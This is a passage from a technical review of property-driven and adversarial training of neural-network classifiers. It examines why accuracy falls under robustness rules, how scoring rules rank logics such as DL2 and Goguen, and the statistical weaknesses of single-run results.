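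Accuracy can fall even when the rule and the labels do not conflict. One rule in the 2024 and 2026 studies requires the network's raw score for the correct class to stay above a threshold. Cross-entropy and prediction accuracy depend only on the differences between scores, so an engineer could add the same large number to all ten of the baseline's scores and satisfy the rule everywhere without changing a single prediction. In the 2026 study, accuracy fell by at most 0.7 points with QLL. But in the 2024 study, with a region of 0.4 and a threshold of 3, the training method reduced accuracy from 96.50% to 93.07% with DL2 and to 94.87% with fuzzy logic, although the rule did not require any loss.

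The Fashion-MNIST results also show that how often a baseline satisfies a rule is, by itself, a poor guide to how much accuracy will drop when training with that rule. The baseline was secure on 1.5% of images for the threshold rule and 35.8% for the clothing and footwear rule, yet training with the threshold rule reduced accuracy less.

### Training data and network size

Adversarial training can raise or lower accuracy depending on the amount of training data. It minimises the task loss at the worst input that a search finds near each example. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that it improved accuracy on unaltered images when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST. As they added images, the benefit shrank, and eventually the adversarially trained networks were less accurate than ordinary ones. With all the data,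 accuracy kept falling as they enlarged the region searched around each example.

A plausible explanation is that a sound rule supplies information that a small dataset lacks, as it did in the low-data language tasks of Nandwani and colleagues. More labels also improve the baseline, so the gap between it and the robust network can widen even as the robust network improves. Unlabelled data may help the robust network more. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that methods using extra unlabelled images move the whole trade-off frontier outward, so a network can be both more accurate and more robust.

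Network size is the least tested of the possible causes. Being accurate at every training image and obeying a rule in the region around each one requires a more complicated function than accuracy alone. The 2026 image networks were kept small, with two convolutional layers of 4 and 8 channels, so that formal verification was feasible. None of the three studies in the table trained both a small and a large network on the same rule and region.

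Training accuracy would help separate these causes, but the three studies report results only on test data. If a network is too small, or the rule contradicts the labels, accuracy should fall on the training images too. If only test accuracy falls, the network has fitted both goals but generalises badly, and more data or stronger regularisation might recover the lost accuracy.

### Is the loss inevitable?

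Flinkow and colleagues treat the drop in accuracy as well known, citing Tsipras and colleagues. The theorem they cite is narrower than this suggests, because it concerns an artificial classification problem built to have the trade-off.

In this problem, each example has a label y, either +1 or −1, and many numerical features. The first feature equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. Every other feature is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, shifted towards y by a small amount η. With 10,000 noisy features and η = 0.03, a single one predicts the label barely better than chance. Their average has the same shift but a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time.

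An adversary who may change each feature by 0.06 can turn the shift of +0.03 into −0.03, and the average then has the wrong sign about 99.9% of the time. A change of 0.06 is far too small to flip the first feature, but that feature is right only 95% of the time. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with error δ on unaltered examples has accuracy of at most 19δ against the adversary, whatever the training method and however much data there is. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy. Using the first feature alone gives 95% on both, so robustness here means giving up almost five points of ordinary accuracy.

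Researchers mainly dispute whether photographs resemble this problem. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance between each image and the nearest image of a different class, defined as the largest difference in any pixel. The smallest distance among the training images was 0.737 for MNIST and 0.212 for CIFAR-10. They prove that if classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and stays correct when any image changes by less than r. Their proof constructs a classifier that picks the class nearest to the input. A change smaller than r can't bring an image closer to a wrong class than to its own.

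Half of 0.737 is about 0.37, so the theorem covers the 2025 MNIST experiment in the table, which used a radius of 0.3, but not the 2024 one, which used 0.4. In the 2025 experiment, regions around images of different digits do not overlap. A continuous function could therefore satisfy the rule exactly by giving the correct digit a probability of 1 throughout each region and changing only in the gaps between regions. This means the pairs of training images did not force any loss of accuracy. The results for the two logics also suggest that some of the loss was avoidable. The network trained with fuzzy logic was 10.7 points less accurate than the one trained with DL2, but its security was no higher (92.18% compared with 92.38%).

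Even at 0.4, a network can satisfy the 2024 rule and still correctly classify two overlapping images with different labels. The rule allows each output to move by 0.1 from its value at the original image, so the outputs for the two images can differ by 0.2. For example, the network can output 0.6 for a 4 and 0.4 for a 9 on one image, and the reverse on the other. Neither prediction is confident, so close pairs like this increase the cross-entropy before they reduce accuracy.

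However, the measurements by Yang and colleagues do not settle the matter, since they concede that separation in a dataset does not prove separation in the population it came from. In the artificial problem, for instance, each example has 10,000 noisy features, and the chance that two examples agree on all of them to within 0.12, twice the adversary's limit, is practically zero. Any dataset drawn from this problem would therefore pass the separation test easily. A classifier could be perfect and robust on that dataset, yet the theorem rules out a good result on new examples.

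Their experiments on training methods are more useful for an engineer. Three robust training methods had large gaps between training and test accuracy. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, narrowed the gap for two of them and improved both their ordinary and robust test accuracy. So those two methods had not reached the Pareto front, and they had lost accuracy partly because they failed to generalise.

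If the accuracy loss comes only from imperfect methods, better methods should eventually remove it, but so far they have only reduced it. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust image classifiers with ordinary ones. Against networks with the same or a similar architecture, the average accuracy loss was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100 with a radius of 8/255, and 8.5 on ImageNet with a radius of 4/255. Under a weaker kind of attack, the loss on CIFAR-10 was 3.5 points. Only two robust networks beat their matched baselines, both by about 0.4 points. The gap has narrowed, but in the latest year the average robust network was still at least 6 points behind the best ordinary one on CIFAR-10 and at least 13 behind on ImageNet.

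These figures are less precise than those from a controlled experiment. Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from published results instead of retraining each network, and about half of the matches used a related architecture. With exact matches only, the average loss for CIFAR-100 drops to 14 points. That is still well above the average for CIFAR-10 at the same radius and image size, so robustness seems to reduce accuracy more with a hundred classes than with ten.

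Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) found in *Robust Alignment* that part of the accuracy loss comes from a minority of images. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 and identified the correctly classified images whose classification an attack could change using a tenth of the usual radius of 8/255. Shrinking or removing the region around these images had almost no effect on the network's overall robustness, and a suitably reduced region improved accuracy on unaltered images. Shrinking the regions around the other images sharply reduced robustness.

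In property-driven training, this would mean using a smaller region for images close to a decision boundary, which Casadio and colleagues' point about ambiguous images supports. Smaller regions there would be a poor choice for a safety rule, because the network would be trained least where violations are easiest to find.

The evidence does not settle whether some loss of accuracy is inevitable on natural images, and it does not support treating the size of any particular loss as a general law. There is even less support for doing so with the drone, whose errors come from rules about speed, pitch and position. The theorem concerns small changes to a classifier's input and has no bearing on whether those rules suit the flight data.

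### How the scoring rule picks the best logic

A study has to combine accuracy and property satisfaction to name a best logic. In the 2024 CIFAR-10 class-similarity experiment, three reasonable ways of combining them each rank a different logic first. The table uses fractions instead of percentages.

| Logic | Accuracy | Accuracy × security | Accuracy × security × constraint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
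| Baseline | 0.628 | 0.232 | 0.151 |
| DL2 | **0.655** | 0.404 | 0.316 |
| Gödel | 0.589 | **0.507** | 0.330 |
| Goguen | 0.525 | 0.418 | **0.408** |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.187 | 0.181 | 0.181 |

Flinkow and colleagues say they scored each logic by the product of accuracy and security. Gödel's logic scores highest on that measure, but their table marks Goguen's in bold as the best. Goguen's scores highest only when the product also includes constraint accuracy, as it explicitly does in their 2025 framework. This three-factor product also ranks the network trained with Łukasiewicz's logic above the baseline, although that network classifies fewer than a fifth of the images correctly.

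Gödel logic's lead depends on its reported security of 86.08%, which is too high because the counterexample search missed violations that random sampling found. Capping security at the constraint accuracy of 65.08% lowers Gödel logic's score from 0.507 to 0.384. Goguen logic then ranks first with 0.418, followed by DL2 with 0.404.

In the 2025 paper, Flinkow and colleagues say they multiply the measures to avoid favouring one over another. Multiplying still lets a gain in one make up for a loss in another, so halving the accuracy raises the score if security more than doubles. When the baseline's security is close to zero, almost any loss of accuracy therefore looks worthwhile. On MNIST, a network that gave every image the same output would be about 10% accurate and fully secure, and would score about 0.1. The 2024 baseline, with 99.17% accuracy and 0.02% security, scores 0.0002.

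An engineer could instead set the largest acceptable loss of accuracy and pick the most secure network within it. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 3 points, the engineer would pick DL2, which has 61.69% security. A limit of 11 points also admits Gödel's and Goguen's logics, and Goguen's has the highest security, at 79.65%, once Gödel's is capped at 65.08%. The choice still depends on the limit, but the limit is explicit, so readers can dispute it.

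### Late epochs and single runs

The 2024 study reports the best of the last five passes through the data, and the 2025 MNIST experiment reports the best of the last ten. Both chose the pass using the same test images that they used for the reported figures. This favours passes that did well on those images by chance, and it can distort the baseline too. On MNIST, the baseline's security of 0.02% corresponds to two of the 10,000 test images. If its pass was also chosen by the product of accuracy and security, a pass with one secure image would have scored about half as much as a pass with two, so differences in accuracy would hardly have affected the choice.

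Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 study reports repeated runs, but the five seeds of the 2026 study give an idea of how much results vary between runs. For Fashion-MNIST networks trained with DL2 on the rule that the correct class must score highest, the standard deviation was 1.7 points for accuracy and 11.3 for security. If the 2024 runs varied as much, the accuracy losses of 10.6 and 14.6 points on Fashion-MNIST would be far too large to be due to chance. The 29-point difference in security between DL2 and fuzzy logic would be only about 1.8 times its standard error, so it is less certain.

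Small drops in accuracy are harder to judge. The best and worst logics differ by only 0.27 points in traffic-sign accuracy, too little to rank them from single runs. The dice test set has 68 images, so one image changes accuracy by about 1.5 points. QLL has a setting for how closely its "and" and "or" follow the maximum and minimum. On the milder dice rule, four values of this setting gave accuracies from 82.9% to 84.4%, compared with 83.8% for the baseline.

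The gap between security and verified satisfaction was even wider for the 2024 threshold rule than for clothing and footwear. Security was 100% with both logics, but of the images where the verifier finished in time, Flinkow and colleagues could verify only 20.51% with DL2 and 9.22% with fuzzy logic. Measured security also depends on the attack. The DL2 networks trained on clothing and footwear were 99.8% secure against a search using the DL2 loss but only 61.8% secure against one using QLL.
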